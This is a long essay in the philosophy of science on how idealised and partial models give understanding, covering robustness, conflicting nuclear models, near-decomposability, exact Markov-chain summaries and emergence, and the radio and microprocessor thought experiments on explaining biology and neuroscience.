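Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that scientists can usefully idealise even things that make a difference. Many causes act on any event, and people can grasp only fairly simple patterns among them, so scientists simplify whatever they aren't interested in. Her example is a can of hairspray in a closed car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises with the temperature, following the pattern in the ideal gas law. The car warms up through the greenhouse effect, with its windows in place of the atmosphere.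 Which pattern someone needs depends on whether they are worried about the can or about a dog in the car.

Whether an idealisation is acceptable therefore depends on what people want to know. Biologists often assume that a population is infinitely large, which removes genetic drift, chance changes in how common a gene variant is. This assumption is useful for seeing what natural selection contributed to a trait, even if drift also contributed a little, but useless for studying drift itself. Potochnik concludes that we shouldn't expect models made for such different purposes to form one coherent account. Marr would have disagreed, since he hoped to link explanations at different levels into a cohesive whole.

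Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, also thinks that idealisations often distort things that matter. He thinks a distorted model can still give true modal information, which is information about what is possible and what would happen under other conditions. His main example is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. Many early Darwinians believed that inheritance blends the parents' traits. If it did, variation would shrink every generation, and natural selection would run out of differences to work on.

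The Hardy-Weinberg model describes an infinite population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. Suppose 60% of the copies of a gene are of type A and 40% are of type B. Then 36% of the offspring (0.6 × 0.6) have two As, 16% have two Bs, and 48% have one of each. The share of A among the offspring's genes is 36% plus half of 48%, which is 60% again. So this kind of inheritance doesn't by itself reduce variation. No real population meets the model's conditions, but biologists still learn something true about real populations from it. If one loses variation, they should look for a cause other than inheritance.

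### Does understanding have to be true?

The philosopher Catherine Elgin draws a more radical conclusion from cases like these. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she calls models "felicitous falsehoods" and holds that understanding is not factive. In her view, to understand a subject is to endorse a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and supports inferences, though some commitments at its centre may be false. She thinks even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns in fluids or populations, so she doesn't regard relying on such falsehoods as a concession to human weakness.

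Elgin also argues from how people learn. An eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes understands evolution better than one who thinks they descended from butterflies. Elgin says the first child is also wrong, strictly speaking, because humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. Astronomers likewise improved their understanding by moving from one false theory to a better one, as when Kepler replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses.

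Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, replies that in such cases people understand more because of the truths they also learn. He imagines a man from Espoo, a Finnish city next to Helsinki, who tells a London bartender that he is from Helsinki. This is false, but the bartender learns that he is Finnish and used to cold winters, and would have learned less from "Espoo". Similarly, the child who believes in ape ancestors will usually also come to believe that humans have non-human ancestors and that they changed gradually.

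Ross supports this with two comparisons. In the first, two children share the false belief that humans descended from apes, but one also thinks the change took place overnight. The other child understands evolution better. In the second, two children both know that humans have non-human ancestors and changed gradually. If one of them also comes to believe that humans descended from apes, and learns nothing else from it, she doesn't seem to understand evolution any better than before.

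Ross applies the same reasoning to idealised models. Crows on an island in British Columbia open whelks by dropping them on rocks, usually from about five metres. A biologist's model shows that this height is a good compromise between the energy the crow uses in flying and the chance that the shell breaks. The model simplifies the sums by treating all flight as horizontal. A reader who doesn't notice this assumption can still learn from the model why the crows choose five metres.

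This seems right about beliefs, since chemists don't believe that molecules have no size. But Elgin has a point that Ross's lists of truths obscure. Chemists keep the gas law because they can use it to answer new questions about new bottles of gas, which they couldn't do if they extracted a fixed list of truths and discarded the law. If understanding is partly an ability, as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold, the false law is part of what chemists use to exercise that ability, although their answers still have to be true, or nearly so.

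She also has to know roughly where the law fails. Someone who took it to be exactly true would get a good result for the ten-litre bottle but wrongly predict 164 atmospheres at 0.15 litres. Ross is right that a person can learn from a model without noticing its idealisations, but that person will probably make more mistakes with it.

Another objection to factive accounts is that many truths don't help. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, imagines a farmer who learns what would happen to his plants if they soaked in coffee for three days and then went into orbit around Mars. Learning this doesn't improve his understanding of the plants in any way that matters to him. Søndergaard concludes that understanding is the ability to use a representation for the purposes that matter in a given situation, and that accuracy counts only as far as it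 makes the representation more usable. The example shows that truth isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't show that truth is unnecessary, because the farmer's plants will die if his beliefs about watering are false.

Spagnesi tries to reconcile false models with factive understanding, but thinks that deriving true explanations from a model isn't enough for understanding. A community could explain human behaviour with astrology and, by luck, get the explanations right. Its members would have derived true explanations from a model, yet they don't seem to understand human behaviour. The same goes for someone who learns why his house burned down from a party guest dressed as a fireman who happened to guess correctly.

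According to Spagnesi, the astrologers lack a systematic comparison between their model and the facts. Physicists measure how far real gases depart from the ideal gas law, using the ratio *PV*/*nRT*, which is always 1 for an ideal gas. For our bottle of carbon dioxide it is about 0.9, if we use van der Waals's figure for the pressure. Nitrogen is close to 1 at room temperature and moderate pressures, but well below 1 at 173 kelvin, where the molecules move more slowly and their attraction has more effect. On this view, the law's failures are as informative as its successes, because each failure calls for an explanation.

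This describes the history of the gas laws well and explains how physicists know where the laws become unreliable. It applies less easily when there is little to compare a model with.

### Models of what could happen

Some models give what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. Schelling's checkerboard model shows how a city could become segregated, but nobody has shown that its mechanism segregated any particular city. Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, argues that such models can still add to understanding. Before Schelling, social scientists believed that only strong prejudice could segregate a city. His model showed that milder preferences could do it too.

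Verreault-Julien's other example is the Hawk-Dove model. Animals of the same species often settle disputes by threatening each other rather than fighting to the death. Many biologists thought this restraint must have evolved because it was good for the group. In the simplest version of the model, "hawks" fight until one of them is injured, while "doves" only threaten, and give way to hawks. If the food is worth 2 points and an injury takes away 10, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, so they average −4. A dove that meets a hawk gets 0. A dove among hawks therefore does better than they do, so restraint can spread even if it doesn't benefit the group.

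Strevens and Khalifa, among others, hold that nobody understands a phenomenon without a correct explanation of it. If merely possible explanations were enough, understanding would be very easy to achieve. Strevens gives the example of young-earth creationists, who believe one great flood carved the Grand Canyon. They have a story about how the canyon could have formed, but nobody would say they understand how it formed.

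Verreault-Julien replies that the flood isn't even a possible explanation, given what geologists know about the age of the canyon, the fossils in its layers and the speed of erosion. He adds that a geologist could still learn from the flood by using a simulation to find out how different the world would have to be for a flood to carve such a canyon. The geologist would then understand better why carving the canyon took slow erosion.

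What counts as possible depends on what people already know about the subject. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has argued that we can't learn what is possible in the world from a model that doesn't resemble it at all. Verreault-Julien accepts that some resemblance is probably necessary, but thinks Schelling's model has enough, since people move house and some care who their neighbours are.

A how-possibly model can correct a belief about what is possible without explaining any particular case. A sociologist before Schelling would have said that a city couldn't be segregated if nobody in it were strongly prejudiced. After seeing his checkerboard model, she would say that it could, so she would have replaced a false belief about segregation in general with a true one. But she could only say that Detroit might still be segregated without strong prejudice, and Strevens and Khalifa are right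 that she doesn't yet have an explanation of Detroit's segregation.

### Levins's trade-off

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that better models won't eventually remove the need for these compromises. He imagined a model of an ecological community that left nothing out. It might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if somebody did, the solution would be too complicated to mean anything to us.

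Computers are far more powerful than they were in 1966, which weakens the objection that nobody could solve the equations but not the objection that nobody would understand the solution.

Levins concluded that biologists have to simplify, and that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Biologists who study a particular fishery often give up generality. They measure what matters to their fish over the next few years and make accurate predictions about those fish only. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They write general equations that have exact solutions but ignore things like the time animals take to grow up. Levins himself preferred to give up precision. He would predict, for example, that one kind of environment will have more specialised species than another, but not how many more.

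The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised this in 1993. They defined a more general model as one that applies to more real systems, and a more realistic model as one that includes more of the variables known to have an effect. They pointed out that on these definitions, a modeller can sometimes improve a model in all three respects at once. Van der Waals's equation, for example, includes two factors that the ideal gas law ignores, and it covers every case that the law covers, because it becomes the ideal gas law when *a* and *b* are zero.

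Levins replied that he had claimed only that modellers can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. He had never denied that they can increase all three at once. A poor model can improve in every respect, but as it gets better, modellers run out of ways to improve one without making another worse. He asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms to an equation if doing so always made it more general, more realistic and more precise.

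I should say the gas example supports Levins too.

We had to put the constants for carbon dioxide into van der Waals's equation to get a pressure of 22.1 atmospheres, and with those constants the equation no longer applies to helium.

If Levins is right, partial models will remain in use. He thought a satisfactory theory of something complex is usually a cluster of models that overlap in some places and fill each other's gaps in others.

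### When models agree

When several models are all false, it is hard to tell which of their results reflect nature and which come from their simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models gave similar results, he called the shared result a robust theorem.

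One of his robust theorems is that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He derived it from three models: one with two kinds of environment, one with a continuous range of environments, and one that included genetics.

He contrasted it with the claim that species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. This follows from a standard equation for population growth, in which *x* is the size of the population, *r* its rate of increase and *K* the number the environment can support:

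d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(*K* − *x*)/*K*.

In this equation, a high *r* makes a small population grow faster but also an oversized one crash faster. Nobody intended the second effect, and it may not be real. The result can also reverse if we add predators. If they kill a fixed proportion *p* of the population each year, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*). When *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, a species with an *r* of 0.2 settles at 500, while a faster breeder with an *r* of 0.5 settles at 800.

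Orzack and Sober objected that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. If biologists knew that one of their models was true, they could trust anything that all the models implied. But Levins thought that all models are partly false, and false models can agree because they share a mistake. Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, thinks that many people are misled by the intuition that such agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the result were false. The agreement may not be a coincidence if the models share a core assumption.

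*Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, by Lehtinen, defends a more modest role for robustness, using a well-known model of predators and prey. Suppose the prey would grow by 40% a year without predators, the predators would die off at 20% a year without prey, and their numbers average 200 and 40. A poison then kills an extra 10% of both each year. Surprisingly, the average number of prey rises to 300, because the predators now die off at 30% a year without prey and need 50% more prey to keep their numbers steady. The average number of predators falls to 30, because the prey now grow at only 30% a year without predators and can withstand fewer of them.

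The original model assumed that prey have nowhere to hide. Later modellers added hiding places and still found that the poison helps the prey and harms the predators. According to Lehtinen, this should make us more confident that the result comes from the way the two species depend on each other, not from the lack of hiding places. Orzack and Sober, now writing with the philosopher Brian McLoone, object that such a discovery is only a mathematical truth, which held all along. Lehtinen replies that people don't know everything that follows from their assumptions, so they can learn by working it out.

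Lehtinen accepts that this alone is not empirical evidence. Robustness mainly helps people understand the model, by showing which of its assumptions matter. To use the model to understand a real sea or forest, they still need evidence that the species there depend on each other as they do in the model.

### When models contradict each other

Nuclear physicists use models of the atomic nucleus that contradict each other. The liquid-drop model treats the protons and neutrons in a nucleus like molecules in a drop of water, each tightly bound to its neighbours. It helps explain fission, in which a large nucleus stretches and splits as a drop might. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves almost independently in its own orbit. This explains why nuclei with certain numbers of neutrons, such as 50, 82 or 126, are unusually stable.

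These are only two of more than thirty models of the nucleus. The philosopher Margaret Morrison, whom Rice quotes, stresses that they make "very different assumptions about exactly the same thing". Elgin sees no problem in principle, since a nucleus can resemble a liquid drop in some respects and a set of shells in others. This would resolve the conflict if the models described different properties, but they conflict over a single property, whether nucleons move independently.

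Rice suggests using each model only as a source of what-if information. Models with incompatible assumptions don't have to lead to incompatible conclusions. A physicist can use the liquid-drop model to work out what would happen if a nucleus stretched, and the shell model to work out what would happen if it gained a neutron, and both conclusions can be true.

This works as long as the physicist knows which model to use. When a nucleus with 126 neutrons gains another, the shell model correctly predicts that the new neutron will be much more loosely bound than the 126th, but the liquid drop model gives no reason to expect such a large change. Someone who had only the two models wouldn't know which to believe.

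Physicists do know from experiments which model suits which questions, and they know part of the reason. Two identical nucleons can't occupy the same state, a rule called the exclusion principle. A collision would usually have to knock nucleons into states that others already occupy, so most collisions can't happen. Nucleons can therefore move almost independently even though the forces between them are strong.

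The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has proposed a more general way to combine models, called integrative pluralism. In her view, models of different causes often only seem to compete, because each describes what a cause would do if it acted alone. Scientists have to combine them to explain a particular case. In an ant colony, for example, genetic differences and individual experience may both affect which ants look for food. Her proposal suits the ants better than the nucleus, where the two models give two accounts of the same motion rather than describing separate causes.

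Using both nuclear models can therefore give understanding of fission and stability but leave a gap in understanding the nucleus itself. A student who has learned both models but not the exclusion principle may answer questions about either model well and still not understand why a nucleus that behaves like a drop has orbits inside it.

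## When can one level be reasoned about without the levels below it?

Chemists seldom need to know which model of the nucleus is right. To work out how carbon burns, they need the electric charge of each nucleus and perhaps its mass, but not the liquid-drop or shell model. Nuclear physicists do need those models, so whether people can ignore a lower level depends on the system and on what they want to know about it. In some cases we can say exactly how.

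### Near-decomposability

Simon thought scientists can treat complicated things as units because many systems are "nearly decomposable". The parts of such a system form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. Each group behaves almost independently of the others over a short time, and over a long time it depends only on their total or average behavior.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between the cubicles in each room let a lot through.

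For example, suppose two rooms are side by side, with two cubicles each, all in a row. The cubicles in the first room start at 14 and 22 °C, and those in the second at 20 and 28 °C. Heat flow through the partition between two cubicles in the same room changes the temperature of each by 1 degree an hour for every degree of difference between them. Through the wall between the rooms, the rate is only 0.02 degrees an hour. After three hours, the two cubicles in each room are within a tenth of a degree of each other, at about 18 °C in the first room and 24 °C in the second. The two rooms take about a week to come within a quarter of a degree of each other.

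Predicting the temperatures on the third day therefore takes only one thermometer per room. Swapping the 14 and the 22 would change the temperatures that day by less than a tenth of a degree. But to predict how warm the first cubicle will be in ten minutes, you have to measure the cubicles.

Chemistry is similar. Breaking a typical covalent bond, which holds atoms together in a molecule, takes roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, but breaking a hydrogen bond between molecules takes only about 10. This is why a chemist can treat a water molecule as a unit. Economies fit this pattern less well. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but Simon pointed out that consumer spending has strong links to nearly all of them.

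Very few of the systems we could imagine are nearly decomposable, but Simon thought such systems were common in nature. He explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches with 1,000 parts and have to stop work to answer the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. Simon estimated that if the phone rings once for every hundred parts added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (A fuller calculation gives about 2,000.) Evolution is also interrupted, so complex organisms should be much more likely to appear if they can form from stable parts.

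The story is about how a system came together, but its parts may not stay separable afterwards. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) quotes Levins's description of systems whose parts "have evolved together, and are not even obviously separable". Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, are an example. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and they can no longer live alone.

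Nearly decomposable systems may also seem common partly because they are the ones scientists can understand. Simon noted that if some complex systems aren't hierarchical, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

### An exact condition

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, but for Markov chains there is an exact condition. A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states at random, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Suppose we group the states and record only which group the system is in. The original chain is "lumpable" if this record is also a Markov chain, whichever state the system starts in.

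*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates a theorem by the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell on when groups of states can be reasoned about without tracking the individual states. All the states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. In one of Kemeny and Snell's examples, tomorrow's chance of sun is the same after rain as after snow, so a forecaster who only wants to predict sunshine can record both as "bad weather".

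Here is a chain with three states, two of which, A1 and A2, we want to group as A.

| Present state | Chance of A1 next | Chance of A2 next | Chance of B next | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A1 and A2 are quite different, but each has a 0.2 chance of moving to B. The summary model therefore needs only two rules: the system moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.4.

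We can use this summary to answer every question about A and B exactly. For example, the chance that a system in A will be in B two steps later is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.28. The full table also gives 0.28, whether the system starts in A1 or A2. We can't use the summary to work out how likely the system is to be in A1, because we stopped distinguishing A1 from A2 when we grouped the states.

If A2's row changes to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the chance of moving to B is still 0.2 from A1 but becomes 0.5 from A2, so no single number gives the chance of moving from A to B.

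No single average gives the right chance of moving from A to B, because that chance depends on what happened before. In the long run this system spends twice as much time in A2 as in A1, which gives an average chance of 0.4. But a system that has just come from B is three times as likely to be in A2 as in A1, so its chance of going straight back is 0.425. If it stays in A for one more step, the chance drops to about 0.396, and if it stays for a long time, to about 0.37. Someone who sees only A and B would have to keep track of how long the system has been in A, and would still predict worse than someone who can see A1 and A2.

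The problem is the grouping, because other groupings of the changed chain give exact summaries. We can group A2 with B, because both have a 0.1 chance of moving to A1. We can also group A1 with B, because both have a 0.3 chance of moving to A2. So one system can have several exact summaries that group its states in overlapping ways, and neither of these two is a level above the other.

Ignoring the lower level can greatly reduce the number of states we have to track. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules, there are over a trillion ways to distribute them, but only 41 possible values for the number on the left. If that number is 30, there is a three-quarters chance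 of picking a molecule on the left, whichever 30 they are. So we need only the number on the left to predict how it will change.

This works because the molecules are interchangeable. If half of them moved more easily than the others, we would have to count the two kinds separately.

Rosas (2025) generalized this in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*. If the rules of a Markov chain stay the same when we swap certain states, grouping the states that we can swap for one another gives an exact summary. A chain with several such symmetries has a hierarchy of exact summaries. Rosas tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which on-off neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. Its 400 neurons stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Summaries that used these symmetries, such as one that tracked the evidence for each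 letter regardless of its orientation, predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than arbitrary summaries of the same size.

Real brains probably don't have such neat symmetries. But a Hopfield network has exact higher levels even though every neuron connects to every other, which makes the network far from decomposable in Simon's sense.

### When details stop mattering

Most scientific explanations aren't Markov chains. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives a condition called conditional irrelevance that applies to causes in general. Changing a system's details may well change an outcome, but the details are conditionally irrelevant to that outcome if changing them makes no further difference once we hold the higher-level variables fixed.

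One of his examples is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The shade of a target matters, since the pigeon will stop pecking if we swap a scarlet target for a green one. But it will keep pecking if we swap the scarlet target for a crimson one, so given that the target is red, the shade is irrelevant. A1 and A2 are like scarlet and crimson in the first version of our chain, but not in the changed version, where moving the system from A1 to A2 raises its chance of reaching B.

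Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that theories like Woodward's can't justify higher-level explanations. She argues that if better explanations answer more what-if questions, an explanation in terms of the smallest parts should always be better, because it includes more of what the outcome depends on. She calls high-level explanations "uniformly impoverished" by this standard.

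Woodward replies that an explanation answers a question only if someone can actually write the answer down. In the mid-1950s Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Woodward also argues that when the details are conditionally irrelevant, the higher-level explanation isn't missing anything that matters to the outcome. He claims only that it is no worse than the detailed one.

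I think the second reply is stronger. The first depends on what people can calculate, so it would fail for someone with unlimited time and memory. But even that person would learn nothing more about B by tracking A1 and A2 in the first chain. Franklin-Hall is right that we can answer more questions with the full table, but the extra questions are all about A1 and A2.

Whether details are conditionally irrelevant depends on the world, not on what scientists would find convenient. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that if fluids were extremely sensitive to microscopic details, we would need to model quarks to model a bulldozer. The condition often holds only in part. For example, a gas's temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict its large-scale behaviour for almost every arrangement of its molecules, but not all. Woodward expects larger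 failures elsewhere, such as between psychology and neurobiology.

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised*, uses partial irrelevance to explain why the discovery of quantum mechanics hardly affected the study of wildebeest migration. Quantum facts matter a great deal to whether there are any wildebeest, since atoms wouldn't be stable if they obeyed classical physics. But once we know the facts that ecologists work with, she argues, most of the quantum details make no further difference to where the herds go.

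### Summaries that only look self-contained

A summary can seem to work perfectly and still leave out something important. For example, suppose A1's row stays the same, but A2's becomes 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, and B's becomes 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

A system that comes from B is now equally likely to arrive in A1 or A2, and this stays true for as long as it remains in A. Someone who watches it arrive from B and records only A and B will therefore see it move from A to B with probability 0.35, however long it has been in A. The records fit a two-state Markov chain exactly. But the probability is 0.2 from A1 and 0.5 from A2, so anyone who can tell A1 from A2 will predict better, and anyone who can push the system into A2 can make a move to B more likely.

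Rosas and colleagues call a level informationally closed if knowing the details below it would not improve predictions about that level. They define causal closure separately, in terms of which differences in the system's past affect the level's future, and prove that the two are equivalent. They point out that our description of the lower level must leave nothing out before we can infer from this what would happen if we interfered with the system.

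Computational closure is a weaker condition than informational closure. For any process, we can build the simplest machine that predicts it by treating two histories as the same whenever they give the same chances for the future. A level is computationally closed if we can get its machine by merging states of the machine for the level below. In the latest version of our chain, the detailed machine has the states A1, A2 and B, and merging A1 and A2 gives the machine for the summary. The summary level is therefore computationally closed, though it isn't informationally closed. In the previous version, it isn't even computationally closed, because the summary machine has to count the steps spent in A, and merging three states can't produce a machine that does this.

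Rosas and colleagues compare causally closed levels to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on individual electrons. Engineers design computers to have this separation. Computational closure alone is more fragile because it can depend on the system starting in the usual way. In our example, a scientist who recorded only A and B might not notice a problem until somebody intervened.

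Even when a level is fully closed, so that we can ignore the levels below it, it may not be worth studying. If we put all three states into one group, the system stays in that group with probability 1, so the summary is exact but uninformative. Rosas and colleagues also point out that pure noise is informationally closed, since knowing the details doesn't help predict it.

### Many rules, one result

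So far we have assumed that we know a system's rules and want to ignore some of its states. But people often don't know the detailed rules. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's states from compressing its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its rules.

A particle that hops along a line could follow either of two rules. Under the first, it moves one place left or right at each step, with equal chances. Under the second, it stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two places left or right, with equal chances. After one step the rules are easy to tell apart, because the chance that the particle is where it started is zero under the first rule and 75% under the second. After a hundred steps, that chance is 8.0% under both.

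The two rules agree in the long run because their steps have the same average (zero) and the same variance, which measures how widely the steps spread. Other details of a rule have almost no effect over many steps.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied a more general version with seven parameters, one for the chance of staying put and one for the chance of moving to each of the three nearest places on either side. They calculated how much small changes in the parameters would affect the results. After one step, all seven parameters mattered equally. After several, a few combinations mattered far more than the rest: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the quantities in the diffusion equation, which physicists can therefore use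 to describe things like ink spreading in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule.

They found something similar in a 13-parameter version of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that influence their neighbours. At the temperature where the grid is about to lose its overall magnetism, many parameters matter to someone who can see every magnet, but the temperature and the outside magnetic field matter much more than the rest to someone who sees only a few widely spaced ones.

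Machta and colleagues report the same pattern in models from other fields, including one of signalling inside cells. In some of them, measuring the least important combination of parameters would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important one. This is encouraging for biologists, who can rarely measure every parameter. But the pattern applies to small changes in the parameters and to experiments on the system's overall behaviour. A drug that blocks one reaction completely is a large change, so its effect may depend on a parameter that hardly mattered before.

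### Maps with gears

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, has argued that the world has a single level and that the others exist only in our models of it. On this view, an aeroplane's wings are nothing more than the particles that make them up. Engineers think about wings because they can't keep track of the particles.

This is a good warning against treating a level as an extra thing, since our chain has no state A besides A1 and A2. But levels are more than a convenience, because the chain determines whether the grouping we choose gives right answers. Grouping A1 with A2 works in the first chain and fails in the second because the chains are different, and this would be true even for someone who could easily remember all three states.

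The forum also uses the term "gears-level" for models that describe the inside of a system. According to LessWrong's *Gears-Level*, a contributor called Valentine introduced it with the example of a box of gears. If you can see only the first and last gears, you can remember that they turn in the same direction without knowing why. If you open the box and find five gears in a row, you can explain it, because neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions. You can also work out that the last gear would turn the other way if someone added a sixth, and would stop if someone removed the third.

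Valentine suggested three tests for such a model. If it turned out to be false, how much else would you learn from that? How hard is it to imagine that the model is right but one of its variables is different? If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the others?

These tests are useful, but they don't really show whether a model describes what is inside a system. The ideal gas law doesn't mention molecules, yet it does well on the last two tests because anyone who knows the amount, volume and temperature of a gas can work out its pressure. LessWrong acknowledges that the tests don't fully define the idea, and quotes Valentine's warning that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness".

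A model of the gearbox still has to stop at some level of detail. Other contributors to the forum have pointed out that a gear makes a good lowest part because we can learn nearly everything about its trillions of atoms that matters to the other gears from one number, its speed of rotation. This is another example of conditional irrelevance, and it no longer holds if we want to know when a tooth will crack.

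### Rosen's objection

In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that no combination of partial models can capture a complex system. He called a system complex if it has no largest model, meaning a model that contains everything in all its other models. Simple systems do have a largest model, and we can assemble it from smaller ones.

The second version of our chain, where grouping A1 with A2 failed, is simple in this sense. One of its exact summaries tracks whether the system is in A1, and the other tracks whether it is in A2. We can rebuild the whole table from these two. From B, for example, the first summary gives a 0.1 chance of moving to A1 and the second gives a 0.3 chance of moving to A2, so the chance of staying in B is 0.6.

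Rosen thought organisms are different because they make the things that make them. Enzymes run a cell's metabolism, metabolism supplies the material for new enzymes, and the cell also makes the machinery that builds the enzymes. A biologist who models one of these processes usually takes the others as given, so a set of such models may describe every process and still leave out the loop that connects them. Rosen concluded that no computer program could fully model an organism. Other theorists dispute this, and some have argued that a program can express such a loop.

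Schierwagen uses Rosen's argument to oppose attempts to understand the brain by taking it apart. He adds that one brain function can involve several scattered areas, and one area can serve several functions. He concludes that cognitive scientists must give up the assumption that they can analyse, understand and duplicate the mind by breaking it into parts.

The mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who expects each mental ability to have its own place in the brain, but not for partial models in general. Schierwagen takes near-decomposability to mean that interactions between the parts are negligible. Simon said they were weak but not negligible, and in his building they slowly bring all the rooms to the same temperature. Also, a system we can't take apart may still have higher levels we can reason about, as the Hopfield network does.

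But if Rosen is right that every set of models of a cell leaves something out, does it follow that nobody can understand a cell?

I don't think understanding something requires a complete model of it. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding comes in degrees and concerns particular aspects of a thing, and if they are right, a partial model can be enough. Similarly, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list will leave some truths about whole numbers unproved, yet plenty of people understand why there are infinitely many primes.

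Rosen could reply that models of a cell leave out the most important thing, the organisation that makes it alive. Someone could answer many questions about enzymes without understanding that organisation. This is a better objection, but Rosen's own work helps to answer it. He explained the organisation of living things with a diagram that uses a few arrows to represent metabolism, repair and replication, and omits nearly all of a cell's chemistry. If the diagram helps us understand what makes a cell alive, then a partial model has given us that understanding.

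His argument does count against understanding when the missing interactions affect the answer to the question someone is asking. A biologist can't use a general proof to find out whether they do. She has to vary the details she left out while holding the summary fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

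## Does complete information about the parts give understanding of the whole?

With a complete model of a cell, a biologist wouldn't have to check whether omitted details matter, but nobody has one. Engineers do have complete descriptions of radios and computer chips, so several scientists have used these machines to ask whether biologists' methods would lead from the parts to an understanding of the whole.

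### Fixing a radio

The cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, but he thought they understood it less as the facts piled up. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he tried to find out why by imagining them applying their usual methods to a problem with a known solution, repairing a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

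His biologists buy a large supply of working radios and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles, to see which damage stops the music. One biologist discovers that the radio needs a long, extendable metal object, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A rival shows that some radios work without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object the radio needs. An engineer would recognise the objects as two aerials for different wavebands and see that the switch selects between them.

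All these findings are true, and Lazebnik asks whether they would help anyone repair the radio. They would if a component had burnt out, since the biologists could replace it with one that looked right. But his radio also has tunable components, and a badly tuned one looks the same and has the same connections as a well tuned one, so a biologist's diagram of arrows between parts doesn't help. An engineer's circuit diagram gives the value of each component, so she can calculate what the radio should do. It also uses standard symbols, so she can spot an amplifier in a radio she has never seen.

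Being able to repair something is a reasonable test of understanding, because a repairer has to work out what would happen if she changed a part, but some repairs need very little understanding. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines researchers who compare 25 working computers with 25 whose disk controllers are broken. They find that controller activity and processor activity are more weakly linked in the broken ones, and they use this to diagnose other computers while still having no idea how a computer works. Repairing a fault that nobody has seen before would be a better test.

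### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out real experiments of this kind on a simulated MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Because transistors behave simply and predictably, this wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip accurately.

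Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were an animal, with three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, a level of access that no neuroscientist has to a brain.

Jonas and Kording also knew what an understanding of the chip should look like, because engineering students learn how processors work. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the chip uses an adder. The adder is made of smaller adders that each handle one binary digit. These are made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both its inputs are 1, and each gate is made of a few transistors. For every module, an engineer knows how the output depends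 on the input and could often build a module that does the same thing in another way. Jonas and Kording count this as a satisfying understanding of the chip.

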